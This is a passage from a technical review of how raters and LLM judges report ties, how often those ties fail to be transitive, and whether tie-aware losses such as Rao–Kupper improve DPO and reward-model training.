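In Peirce and Jastrow's experiment, the card determined the right answer before the subject spoke. Some comparisons between responses also have a right answer, such as which of two solutions contains more arithmetic errors. But if a rater calls two poems equally good and then has to pick one, there may be no right answer. In that case, researchers can only check whether the rater would pick the same poem again, or whether other people agree.

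Repeating a comparison is a weak test of whether a rater can tell two close items apart. If a rater picks one item with probability p each time, and the answers are independent, two answers match with probability p² + (1 − p)². Peirce was right 62% of the time when he had no confidence. Two such guesses about the same pair would match only 53% of the time, and it would take more than a thousand repeated pairs to distinguish that from the 50% expected by chance.

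Repeat data on language model responses are much scarcer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated 68.0% of their preferences after three days. The rate was 58.6% (17 of 29) where they had first answered "slightly better" and 73.9% (34 of 46) where they had answered "much better", but with so few comparisons the difference could easily be chance. Participants could answer "about the same", and switching to that answer counted as not repeating the preference. Random answers would therefore match less than half the time, or about 41% if participants chose "about the same" as often as in the main dataset. All 75 pairs began with a stated preference, so the results don't show what people choose after first reporting a tie.

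Some raters are far more consistent. *PriorProof* (2026), a study of how to measure the novelty of techniques in formal mathematical proofs, had four raters compare 12 pairs of proofs three times each. Three of them made the same choice all three times for 11, 11 and 9 pairs, compared with the 3 expected from random answers. The researchers excluded the fourth, who did so for only 4 pairs. They settled on this test after calculating their results with all four raters, so these figures do not show how common such consistency is.

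Even a consistent rater may not have had a preference before being asked. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators often answer without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot. In PRISM, a dataset of human ratings, one annotator scored the same exchange of greetings with a language model three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which an annotator's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and attributed 25 to the lack of any real preference and 14 to preferences formed on the spot. In one of those 14, an annotator gave 87 points and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

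Ghafouri and colleagues found evidence that such answers can affect the overall result in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators rated harm about 13 points higher on average than the other half. This difference is hard to explain if inconsistency is only random error around a shared opinion.

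Forced choices could have a similar problem. If raters without a preference tend to pick the longer response, a Bradley–Terry model will learn that tendency as if it were quality. A "same" option lets these raters avoid picking either response. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option dramatically changed the distribution of answers.

The 18.6% figure does not apply directly to pairwise data, however. An annotator who scores every prompt 13 points lower than everyone else still puts the prompts in the same order, so this difference in leniency does not affect pairwise comparisons. The filter may also have removed lenient annotators rather than unreliable ones, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether filtering improves reward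 models.

An annotator who picks A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference that is worth training on. But the same 75% could come from an annotator who has no preference and usually picks whichever response comes first, if A came first in most of the comparisons. Swapping the order of the responses would expose that habit, but not a habit of picking the longer response. Whether favouring length counts as a bias or a preference depends on what the developer wants the reward model to learn.

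## How often ties fail to be transitive

Raters who answer carelessly or without an opinion produce non-transitive triples by accident, so a raw count means little without a baseline. Suppose a rater compares three responses in all three pairs and answers "same" 35% of the time, at random, whatever the responses are like. Two ties and one preference always make a non-transitive triple, whichever pair has the preference. The chance of this is

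3 × 0.35² × 0.65 = 0.24

so about 24% of triples would be non-transitive. With a tie rate of 10%, the figure falls to 2.7%. It peaks at 44% when two thirds of pairs tie. Two datasets with different tie rates can therefore have very different counts for reasons unrelated to how people perceive sameness.

A threshold model is a better baseline. It assumes that response scores are spread evenly over some range and that a rater who never errs answers "same" whenever two scores differ by less than a fraction δ of that range. For δ up to one half, the share of triples with exactly two ties is 3δ² − 4δ³. At a tie rate of 35%, δ is 0.194 and 8% of triples are non-transitive.

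| How the rater produces ties in 35% of pairs | Non-transitive triples, out of all triples | Non-transitive triples, out of those with at least two ties |
|---|---|---|
| Ties are an equivalence relation | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed threshold, no noise | 8% | 46% |
| At random | 24% | 85% |

Noise in a threshold rater's answers raises the rate of non-transitive triples from 8% towards 24%. It can also produce them when the responses are equally good. Under the Rao–Kupper model with a threshold of 1.5, three responses with the same score tie in 64% of comparisons, and 44% of such triples are non-transitive. A high rate is therefore not evidence that the responses differ in quality.

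When a triple has exactly two ties, the position of its one stated preference is more informative than the rate of such triples. With scores of 0, 1 and 2 and the same threshold, 37% of triples have exactly two ties, almost the same as the 36% expected from random ties at the same overall rate. But the preference falls between the best and worst responses 53% of the time in the threshold model, compared with a third of the time if ties are random. A researcher could fit scores and a threshold to the answers, simulate new answers from the fitted model, and compare the two sets of triples. If transitivity failed more often in the real answers than in the simulated ones, that would suggest the answers depend on something one score cannot express, such as several attributes.

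### A search for sorites series in perception

Psychologists at Purdue University looked for non-transitive matches by having people adjust one item until it matched another. Three participants, one of them a co-author of the study, saw three circles on a screen, each with a fixed dot at its centre and a second dot that they could move with a trackball. They moved the dot in circle 1 to match the one in circle 3, then the dot in circle 2 to match circle 1, then the dot in circle 3 to match circle 2, and repeated the cycle. Before each adjustment, the computer shifted the dot at random so that participants could not leave it where it was.

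If small mismatches accumulated in one direction, the dots would move further that way on each trip round the circles, just as each of Luce's cups has slightly more sugar than the last. Each participant completed 20 sessions of 219 adjustments, half clockwise and half anticlockwise. This gave 720 changes in position from one round to the next for each circle and direction. The psychologists tested whether the horizontal and vertical changes each had a mean of zero, a median of zero and a symmetric distribution.

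Two of the 108 tests gave a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the five or so expected by chance, and none gave one below 0.01. Most of the average changes were a few seconds of arc, much smaller than a pixel, which spanned 62 seconds of arc. The tests would almost certainly have detected a drift of one pixel per round.

This is good evidence against a steady drift, but a range of positions could still have looked the same to participants. A participant who stopped adjusting as soon as the dot was within two pixels of a match would stop on either side about equally often, so the average change would still be zero. The experiment follows the approach of Dzhafarov and Colonius, who compute a single match from many answers. The experimenters accept that a looser definition of a match would allow non-transitive series.

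They also exclude preferences, because a person can be indifferent between two cups that taste clearly different. Raters who call two language model responses a tie can usually tell them apart too, so an experiment on the position of dots has little bearing on how often their ties are transitive.

### What LLM judges do with three responses

The most direct counts come from LLM judges, because developers can cheaply have them compare every pair in a set. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts both non-transitive triples and chains of preferences in which a beats b and b beats c, but c beats or ties with a. Wang and colleagues combined 80 questions from MT-Bench, a general test for chatbots, with 500 harder ones from ArenaHard, which come from real users. They collected responses from strong and weak language models and had each judge compare the responses in pairs.

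Their main results give the share of sets of four or five responses that contain at least one failure of either kind:

| Judge | Sets of four, usual method | Sets of four, with remedy | Sets of five, usual method | Sets of five, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.4% | 8.1% | 54.7% | 17.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.3% | 3.8% | 37.0% | 8.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.2% | 1.9% | 15.2% | 4.4% |
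| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 2.8% | 24.3% | 6.0% |

These rates are higher than the rates for triples because a set of four fails if any of its four triples fails. For GPT-4o, 11.7% of sets of four failed, so between 2.9% and 11.7% of triples failed. Wang and colleagues report that most failures came from contradictory ties rather than chains of preferences.

They give rates for triples only in a smaller experiment with 120 ArenaHard questions, in which judges compared responses separately on factuality, coherence and helpfulness. On average, 18.3% of triples failed with Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, 17.4% with Qwen2.5-32B and 19.6% with Gemma-2-27B. For Llama-3.1-70B, 44.7% of sets of four contained a failure, about six times the 7.2% in the main experiment. One likely reason for the difference is that the main dataset had equal numbers of responses at every quality level, which made many comparisons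 easy.

Training for other tasks may also affect consistency. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason step by step, had failures in 44.6% of sets of four, more than twice the original model's rate. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics weakened its ability to judge, though they tested only one such model.

### Ties that come from the order of the responses

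LLM judges often favour a response because of its position in the prompt, so researchers show each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts differ. Many of the ties in these counts arose this way, rather than from the judge answering "same".

This rule can turn a position bias into a threshold. Suppose a judge adds a bonus of 1 to whichever response comes first and never declares a tie. If two responses are 0.6 apart in quality, the judge picks the first one in both orders, so the verdicts contradict each other and the researchers record a tie. If the responses are 1.2 apart, the better one wins both times. Three responses with scores of 0, 0.6 and 1.2 therefore form a non-transitive triple. The recorded answers form a semiorder with a threshold of 1, although the judge has no reporting threshold.

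Wang and colleagues propose a remedy that uses the probability the judge gives to each verdict. Suppose that in one order the judge gives 0.60 to A, 0.30 to B and 0.10 to a tie, and in the other order 0.35 to A, 0.55 to B and 0.10 to a tie. The usual method records a tie because the most likely verdict changed. The remedy adds the probabilities from both orders, giving 0.95 for A, 0.85 for B and 0.20 for a tie, and records a win for A.

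Removing ties lowers the number of non-transitive triples even if the verdicts that replace them are arbitrary. If ties were random, cutting the tie rate from 35% to 10% would cut the share of non-transitive triples from 24% to 2.7%. The lower failure rates in the table therefore don't show that the remaining ties are closer to an equivalence relation.

Agreement with human-checked verdicts rose from 78.7% to 81.5% for GPT-4o and from 72.1% to 78.9% for Llama-3.2-3B. This is weaker support than it seems, because a tie always counts as wrong when the checked verdict names a winner, whereas a coin flip would be right half the time. The method also lets users declare a tie whenever the two highest totals are within a chosen margin, which reintroduces a reporting threshold.

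### Failures are most common among similar models

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) studied how failures depend on the models being compared. They used AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions, with OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. Each judge compared every pair twice in each order. The researchers averaged the judge's stated probabilities and recorded a tie if the average was between 47.5% and 52.5%.

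Three items form three pairs, and each pair has three possible answers, so there are 27 possible patterns. A weak order allows 13 of them. Xu and colleagues count the other 14 as failures, although their list appears to contain a misprint. Six of the 14 are non-transitive triples, in which two pairs tie and the third does not. Two are cycles, and in the remaining six, A is preferred to B and B to C, but A and C tie.

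| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, with tie band | GPT-4-Turbo, without | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with tie band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three far apart | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| Best far ahead, other two close | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Worst far behind, other two close | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| Neighbours close | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

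A triple that fails only when there is a tie band must contain a tie, so the table implies that ties were involved in at least two thirds of GPT-4-Turbo's failures and at least nine tenths of GPT-3.5-Turbo's. Moving the edges of the band would change these rates even if the judge stayed the same.

GPT-4-Turbo's judgements were non-transitive most often when neighbouring models were close in ability. Each row of the table covers only one trio of models, but Xu and colleagues found the same pattern across all trios from a pool of 20. A threshold model predicts this pattern because ties are rare when responses are far apart, and the chance baseline predicts it because similar models produce more ties. GPT-3.5-Turbo did not show this pattern, and Xu and colleagues think it was mostly unable to distinguish better responses from worse ones. Its preferences depended so heavily on the position of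 the responses that they often averaged out to about 50%.

Position had a large effect on GPT-4-Turbo too. In the trio with close neighbours, order changed at least one of its three verdicts on 588 of the 805 instructions. Those instructions produced 67 of the 68 failures, and the other 217 produced one. This suggests that most of these failures came from recording order effects as ties, although order is also more likely to change a judge's verdict when responses are close in quality.

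Xu and colleagues conclude that letting the judge declare a tie makes its preferences less transitive. Their counts only partly support this. When GPT-4-Turbo wrote out its reasoning first, adding a tie option raised transitivity failures from 47 to 92 if only exact ties counted, but lowered them from 153 to 144 with the tie band. When the judge also had a checklist of criteria, failures rose from 52 to 139 with exact ties only and from 177 to 193 with the tie band.

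Failures of transitivity on single instructions largely disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over all of AlpacaEval. They computed each model's win rate against every other model and found no cycles among the 20 models. This averaging helps leaderboards but not reward models.

### A measure that exaggerates the problem

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, report a much higher figure for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max, but as a share of responses rather than of triples. On average over five test sets, they count 67.96% of responses as non-transitive. For each AlpacaEval instruction, they draw an arrow from the losing response to the winning one, and arrows in both directions if the verdict depends on the order. They then find groups of three or more responses in which a path of arrows leads from every response to every other, and count every response in such a group as non-transitive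 unless all pairs in the group tie.

A judge who consistently applies one score and a threshold could reach 100% on this measure. Suppose seven responses, the number Yu and colleagues compared for each instruction, form a row in which each ties with its neighbours and beats everything further down. The ties link all seven into one group, so all seven count as non-transitive. But only five of the 35 triples are non-transitive, and the judge's answers form a semiorder. The measure shows how far a chain of ties can spread, which matters to developers who want to merge tied responses into classes, but it does not show how often judges contradict a single score.

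Yu and colleagues also tested whether filtering the training data can reduce these failures. Within each group, they ranked responses by their number of wins, counting a tie as a win for both sides, and kept only the verdicts that agreed with this ranking, about 80% of the data. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts. The share of responses in non-transitive groups averaged 64.28% after training on all the data and 50.50% after training on the filtered data. In a smaller comparison, removing a fifth of the data at random made little difference, so the improvement did not come from having less data.

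Agreement with human annotators rose only from 66.5% to 67.1% on a test with about 650 questions. A judge can evidently learn to give more transitive verdicts without becoming much better at predicting people's preferences. As in Xu and colleagues' experiments, adding a tie option worsened the original judge's results, raising the average share for Qwen2.5-Max to about 77%.

### Newer judges and human raters

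All these judges date from early 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released several generations of stronger models, so these failure rates should not be applied to current judges. The larger Llama models were more consistent than the smaller ones, but Wang and colleagues found that Gemma-2-9B had fewer failures than Gemma-2-27B.

The tie rate of a later model, OpenAI's GPT-5, limits how many triples can be non-transitive. In Landesberg's experiment, GPT-5 declared ties in only 3.9% of direct comparisons. If the same rate held across all pairs in a large collection of triples, each triple would contain 0.117 ties on average. A non-transitive triple contains two ties, so at most 5.9% of triples could be non-transitive, and random ties would produce only 0.4%. This limit covers only declared ties, and the tie rate could be higher if a tie were also recorded whenever the order of presentation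 changed the verdict.

Nobody seems to have published a count of non-transitive triples in the human preference data that developers use to train reward models. Most of these datasets could not provide one, because each response appears in only one comparison, the pairs come from rankings, or raters had no "same" option. Even where all three pairs in a triple were compared, different raters may have judged them.

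About 26% of the annotations in MultiPref are ties, which allows a rough estimate of how often ties would be non-transitive. Suppose a rater compared three responses in all pairs and tied at that rate. About 5% of triples would be non-transitive if the rater tied whenever two scores differed by less than a fixed threshold, with no noise and evenly spread scores. If ties were random, the figure would be about 15%. Closer responses would produce more ties and probably a higher share of non-transitive triples, as they did for GPT-4-Turbo.

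## Whether modelling ties gives better reward models

Developers can test whether a loss with room for ties improves training without knowing how often human ties fail to be transitive. The first experiments of this kind on language models date from 2024. Most of them used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which treats changes in a language model's own probabilities as the reward. Let π(a) be the probability that the trained model writes response a, and π₀(a) the probability that the starting model does. The reward gap between a and b is then

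d = β × (log(π(a) / π₀(a)) − log(π(b) / π₀(b)))

Two responses with equal rewards need not be equally likely. If the starting model is twice as likely to write a as b, a gap of zero means that the trained model is too. Chen and colleagues show what ordinary DPO aims for when a share p of raters prefers a:

new odds of a against b = old odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

With β = 0.1, a 60% to 40% split multiplies the odds by 58, while an even split leaves them unchanged. Treating a tie as an even split therefore keeps the model at its starting point for that pair. This is a form of regularisation, which stops a model from fitting its training data too closely.

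A non-transitive triple causes the same conflict as under the half-win rule, because if the odds of both tied pairs stay unchanged, the odds of a against c must too.

### Where the ties came from

Most of the experiments used artificial ties. For translation, Chen and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model to generate 32 translations of each sentence, and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure that compares a translation with a reference. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair, and the two closest in score formed a tied pair. For summarisation, they trained a model with ordinary DPO on a dataset of human comparisons without ties, then treated the pair with the smallest reward gap for each prompt as a tie.

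Liu, Ge and Zhu, who derived the correction for gaps fitted to forced choices, used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which raters had to pick a winner. They used two language models to label pairs as ties when the responses were equally good. Of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 labelled 847 as ties and Qwen2 labelled 3,553. The researchers name the lack of human-labelled ties as their main limitation.

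Guo and colleagues used UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 scored each response, and counted equal scores as ties. These make up 17.0% of its 383,000 pairs. A popular two-way version of the dataset still contains 12.1% of such pairs, with one response in each marked as preferred. Guo and colleagues also trained on visitors' votes from Arena, including ties.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, trained separate reward models instead of using DPO. They simulated raters' answers from the scores of a larger reward model.

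| Study | What counted as a tie | Share of ties in training |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, translation | Two closest translations by BLEURT | 50% |
| Chen and colleagues, summarisation | Closest pair for each prompt by DPO reward | 15% |
| Liu, Ge and Zhu | Pairs a language model called equally good | Up to 100% |
| Guo and colleagues, UltraFeedback | Equal scores from GPT-4 | 0 to 30% |
| Guo and colleagues, Arena | Visitors' votes | 0 or 17% |
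| Liu, Pan and colleagues | Simulated answers | 0 to 100% |

The data in these experiments can contain few, if any, non-transitive triples. The ties in UltraFeedback come from equal scores, so they are transitive. Chen and colleagues chose only one tied pair per prompt, and a non-transitive triple needs two. Arena visitors compare only two responses at a time, and a triple needs three. The experiments can therefore test whether a loss should allow for ties, but not whether it should allow for non-transitive ties.

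### Ties entered as ties instead of wins

Chen and colleagues first added the tied pairs to the training data for ordinary DPO, with the higher-scoring response as the winner. At nearly every distance from the starting model, the results were worse than with clear pairs alone. They then trained on the same data with the Rao–Kupper and Davidson losses. These models performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone, and they stayed closer to the starting model. The researchers also compared different values of β, which controls how far DPO moves from the starting model. At the same distance, the two tie losses gave better results than ordinary DPO, so restraining ordinary DPO more strongly would not have had the same effect.

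The tie losses also changed how the models scored new translations. The next table shows the gaps at β = 0.1 on sentences outside the training data.

| Training | Average gap, clear pairs | Standard deviation of gap, tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 | 13.2 |
| Ordinary DPO, ties entered as wins | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper loss with ties | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Davidson loss with ties | 4.6 | 2.0 |

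Ordinary DPO often gave two nearly equal translations a larger reward gap than it gave the average pair with a clear preference. The tie losses reversed this. Shrinking every gap by the same factor would not change which gaps were larger, so the models had learned something about which pairs were close. But BLEURT scores determined the ties in both the training and test data, and also measured the quality of the translations. Human readers might have considered different translations equally good.

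Liu, Ge and Zhu trained two versions of a 2.8-billion-parameter model on mixtures of tied and untied pairs. One used the Rao–Kupper loss, and the other used ordinary DPO with the human raters' original forced choice for every pair. A different language model from the one that had labelled the ties then compared the two. The Rao–Kupper version won more often as the share of ties rose, and it won well over half the time when all the training pairs were ties.

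They take this as evidence that tied pairs improve the reward model, but the result with only ties has a simpler explanation. In DPO, the trained model begins as a copy of the starting model, so every reward gap is zero. The loss for a tie is lowest at a gap of zero and has no slope there, so the Rao–Kupper version should hardly change when trained only on ties. Its better result suggests that leaving the model alone was better than training it on forced choices between responses that another model had rated equal. This supports dropping such pairs as much as modelling them.

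Arena provides the only direct test with ties that people declared. Guo and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B with and without ties, then checked how often it ranked untied test pairs as the voters had. Ordinary DPO fell from 77.5% to 76.3% when ties made up 17% of the data. The result for the threshold loss depended on the threshold:

| Threshold | Accuracy without ties | Accuracy with 17% ties |
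|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 76.8% | 78.5% |
| 0.2 | 77.0% | 77.9% |
| 0.5 | 77.5% | 77.9% |
| 0.8 | 77.3% | 76.4% |

The paper's main comparison with other methods uses the figures in the first row, where ties help most. Even there, the model trained with ties beats ordinary DPO trained without them by only one percentage point, which is about one standard error on Guo and colleagues' UltraFeedback test set of 1,500 pairs. The drop at 0.8 may partly come from the scoring, which counts a prediction as right only if a win for the preferred response is the most likely of the three outcomes. When the threshold is above about 0.69, a tie is the most likely outcome for a close pair.

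On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions whose answers are scored by GPT-4, adding the Arena ties raised the score of the model trained with the threshold loss from 5.52 to 5.83. But methods that don't model ties also improved. Ordinary DPO rose from 5.50 to 5.71, and two others rose by 0.06 and 0.07. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from adding the pairs, which were real conversations with users, rather than from treating them as ties.

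### Gains without any ties

A threshold loss can help even when the training data contain no ties. Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on sets of 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs and scored it on MT-Bench:

| Share of ties | Ordinary DPO | Threshold loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.46 | 6.74 | 0.28 |
| 10% | 6.35 | 6.62 | 0.27 |
| 20% | 6.20 | 6.41 | 0.21 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 6.24 | 0.10 |

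The threshold loss had its largest advantage when the data had no ties, and both methods got worse as ties replaced clear pairs. Better modelling of ties cannot explain an advantage on data without ties, where the threshold acts only as a constant margin.

The results for Llama 3-8B were different. The threshold loss led by 0.05 without ties and by 0.18 with 20% ties, but trailed by 0.02 with 30% ties. With 30% ties, the model trained with this loss averaged 71.13 on six tests of knowledge and reasoning, barely above its 71.06 before any preference training. Such tests are a poor measure of whether a model has learned people's preferences.

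Liu, Ge and Zhu also found gains on data without tie labels. They applied their correction to forced choices in HH-RLHF, assuming that raters who saw no difference had guessed. In a 160-million-parameter model, accuracy rose from 53.3% to 60.4% at the best threshold. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the corrected version won 55.8% of decided comparisons with Llama 3 as the judge and 53.7% with Qwen2.

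The accuracy gain is less certain than it looks because the test set seems to have only 240 pairs. The four reported accuracies, one with no threshold and three with different thresholds, are all whole multiples of 1/240 to the precision given. If the test set is that small, the improvement is 17 more correct answers. The correction also works as a margin that grows with the gap, so its success does not show that raters guess when they see no difference.

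### The size of the gaps

Liu, Pan and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on regularisation. They code every answer as a number between 0 and 1, with a tie as 0.5, and use no threshold. They assume that the average answer across all raters equals the share of people who prefer the first response, whatever answers the interface allows. For example, if 80% of people prefer the first response, *a*, the simulated raters in the three-answer version choose *a* 60% of the time and "same" 40% of the time, so the average is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

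Under that assumption, they prove that finer answers never raise the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a family of models can fit random noise. The experiments agree. They trained a reward model with 1 billion parameters on four versions of the same dataset and tested it on RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models:

| Answers in the training data | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Accuracy on RewardBench |
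|---|---|---|
| Two | 93.3% | 76.7% |
| Three | 93.6% | 80.2% |
| Five | 93.7% | 81.0% |
| Exact shares | 93.8% | 81.9% |

The simulation may overstate the benefit of offering human raters a third answer, "same". When 80% of people prefer a, 20% of the two-way labels favour b, but none of the three-way labels do, because every rater who preferred b has become part of a tie. According to Saravanan and colleagues' theorem, an 80% split allows at most 40% ties. Human raters who can answer "same" will still sometimes choose the less popular response, so their labels would be noisier.

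In a second experiment, Liu, Pan and colleagues kept the number of pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. They measured how closely the predicted probabilities matched those of the larger reward model, using a loss that is about 0.69 for a model that always predicts 50%. A reward model with 2 billion parameters, trained without ties, ranked 93.6% of held-out pairs correctly but had a loss of 6.48. It must have given probabilities near 0% or 100% for many pairs that it ranked wrongly or for which the probability should have been closer to 50%. When ties made up a quarter of the data, the loss fell to 0.60. Accuracy improved much less, rising to 94.7% on held-out pairs and from 83.2% to 84.9% on RewardBench.

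The ties therefore corrected the size of the gaps between scores much more than the order of the responses. The size of the gaps matters for reinforcement learning, but hardly for picking the best of several responses. When every training pair was a tie, accuracy on RewardBench fell to 49%, because a model can fit every tie by giving all responses the same score.

Liu, Pan and colleagues conclude that a threshold model is unnecessary. They argue that a reward model only has to capture the general direction of people's preferences, whereas a football forecaster has to estimate the chance of a draw. They also object that a threshold is one more number to tune, and that graded answers would need several thresholds.

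### Learned thresholds and fixed margins

Afsharrad and colleagues answer the objection about tuning by learning the thresholds from graded answers during training. They compare their method with three others whose numbers the developer sets by hand. The first is Llama 2's margin. The second multiplies the loss by 3, 2 or 1 according to the strength of the preference. The third replaces each grade with a probability, such as 0.95 for the strongest preference and 0.65 for the weakest, which extends the half-win rule to graded answers.

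All these methods learn from the same graded answers, so a difference between them is unlikely to come from one method using data that others discard. Afsharrad and colleagues report that learned thresholds matched or outperformed the fixed numbers on several benchmarks covering chat, reasoning and safety. This is the most relevant evidence so far for modelling how raters report their preferences, but it covers the whole grading scale and does not isolate ties.

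Their models also predict the strength of a preference to within one grade about 85% of the time, but this test is lenient. On HelpSteer3's scale from −3 to 3, a model that always answers 2 or −2 is within one grade of every stated preference whose direction it gets right. It could reach 85% by picking the better response 85% of the time, without learning anything about strength.

### Separating the explanations

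A tie loss might help because it uses data that developers would otherwise discard, because it restrains the scores, or because it describes raters' ties more accurately. A developer could separate these explanations by training reward models in five ways on one set of clear pairs and one set of human-declared ties:

| Training | Comparison | What an improvement would show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Bradley–Terry loss, clear pairs only | — | — |
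| 2. As 1, plus a penalty on large gaps | With 1 | Restraint alone helps |
| 3. As 1, plus a constant margin | With 1 | The margin alone helps |
| 4. As 3, plus ties as half-wins | With 3 | The tied pairs are useful |
| 5. As 4, but with the Rao–Kupper loss for ties | With 4 | The tie model is useful |

The margin in the last three rows should equal the threshold. Otherwise, the Rao–Kupper loss would also differ from the half-win rule in how it treats pairs with a clear preference. If the fourth model beats the third but not the second, the ties may only be acting as a regularizer.

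Guo and colleagues ran the first, third and fifth of these. But in their UltraFeedback experiments, ties replaced clear pairs instead of adding to them, so those experiments did not measure the gain from keeping ties that would otherwise be thrown away. Liu, Pan and colleagues also kept the amount of data constant. They argue that dropping ties would do even worse than training on the same number of clear pairs, because it leaves less data.

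Chen and colleagues added tied pairs to the clear ones. If BLEURT orders the responses in a tied pair almost at random, each is about equally likely to be labelled the winner, so their ordinary DPO with ties resembles the half-win rule on average. The better results from the Rao–Kupper and Davidson losses would then favour modelling ties over counting them as half-wins. But both losses also change how clear pairs are treated, and random winners add noise that half-wins do not.

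None of these studies, in their main results, compares half-wins with a threshold loss on the same human-declared ties while keeping the margin constant. The gains on data without ties show that a margin can help by itself, and the large fall in Liu, Pan and colleagues' loss shows that ties can restrain overconfident scores. The evidence that modelling ties more accurately improves reward models is much weaker.

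### Tests that include ties

A test must include tied answers to show whether a reward model handles ties well. RewardBench 2 (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has a subset called Ties for questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model gets credit for scoring every correct answer above every wrong one, and also for keeping the gap between correct and wrong answers larger than the spread among the correct ones.

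Suppose a model scores the correct answers "red", "green" and "blue" at 2.0, 1.8 and 1.5, and the wrong answer "brown" at 0.4. The correct scores span 0.5, and the lowest is 1.1 above the score for "brown", so the model passes. If two answers tie when their scores differ by less than a cut-off, any cut-off between 0.5 and 1.1 makes all the correct answers tie with each other and none tie with "brown". Multiplying every score by ten would not change the result.

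These ties are transitive because they depend on whether each answer is correct. The subset therefore tests whether a reward model can recognise an equivalence class, not whether it can reproduce non-transitive ties. Passing it also doesn't guarantee that a language model trained on the scores will treat the correct answers alike. With a penalty weight of 0.1, "red"'s lead of 0.5 over "blue" would multiply its odds by about 148 at the optimum, so the language model would nearly always answer "red".

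A method from machine translation fits the view that one score is enough. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) proposes tie calibration for automatic measures of translation quality. The measure scores every translation, and two translations count as tied if their scores differ by no more than a cut-off. Researchers choose the cut-off that makes the resulting labels (better, worse or tied) agree most often with people's judgements.

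For example, suppose five pairs have score gaps of 0.01, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.20. People call the first, third and fourth pairs ties, and prefer the higher-scoring translation in the other two. If only identical scores count as ties, the measure agrees with people on two pairs. If gaps of up to 0.05 count as ties, it agrees on four. Calibration doesn't change the scores, so it can't correct a measure that puts translations in the wrong order.

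Like other cut-offs on a score, this one can produce non-transitive ties. The human ties in this work are transitive, however, because each translation's human rating is the sum of the penalties for its errors, and two translations tie when their sums are equal.

Chen and colleagues tested how well each model distinguished tied translations from clear pairs, using the Rao–Kupper formula with a fixed threshold that counts a reward gap below about 0.85 as a tie. Ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs recognised 87% of the clear pairs but only 33% of the ties, while the model trained with the Rao–Kupper loss recognised 75% of the clear pairs and 72% of the ties. On clear pairs, ordinary DPO's gaps were nearly three times as large as the other model's, so the same cut-off made it much harder for ordinary DPO to label a pair as a tie. Calibrating the cut-off separately for each model on other data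 would make the comparison fairer and show how much of the difference remains.

### Small losses that add up

A developer who compares each version of a language model only with the previous one could end up with a model clearly worse than the first, because each decline is too small to notice. Training on ties could cause such a decline. Suppose each sentence of padding lowers the quality of a response by 0.1, and a perfectly consistent rater answers "same" when two responses are less than 1 apart. If the responses in each training pair differ by at most five sentences of padding, the rater calls every pair a tie. A reward model trained on these ties learns that padding doesn't affect quality.

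The reward model may also have a small flaw that adds 0.01 to the score for each extra sentence. At the penalty weight Meta used for its smaller Llama 2 models, even this small advantage is enough to push training towards longer responses. If each new version wrote five more sentences than the last, raters comparing the two would keep answering "same", but after four versions responses would be 20 sentences longer and 2 points worse.

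Noise in raters' answers makes this less likely. Under the Rao–Kupper model with a threshold of 1.5, raters comparing two responses 0.1 apart prefer the better one 20% of the time and the worse one 17% of the time. With enough comparisons, a reward model could learn from this difference that padding is slightly harmful. Forced choices would also show that padding is harmful if raters who must choose follow the same faint impression. Pairs that differ by 20 sentences would show it with far fewer comparisons.

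Modelling ties could either prevent this kind of decline or make it worse. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, ordinary DPO produced large reward gaps between translations of almost equal quality, and a language model trained further on such rewards would change its behaviour for no good reason. Tie losses greatly reduced those gaps, but they would also reduce gaps that reflected real differences in quality too small for raters to report. Staying close to the starting model, as Chen and colleagues' models did, limits how much the model changes but does not ensure that it improves.

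The training results above compare finished models with each other or with fixed reference answers, so they would not reveal a gradual decline. Developers could test for this by saving several versions of a language model during training and having raters compare each with both the previous version and the first.
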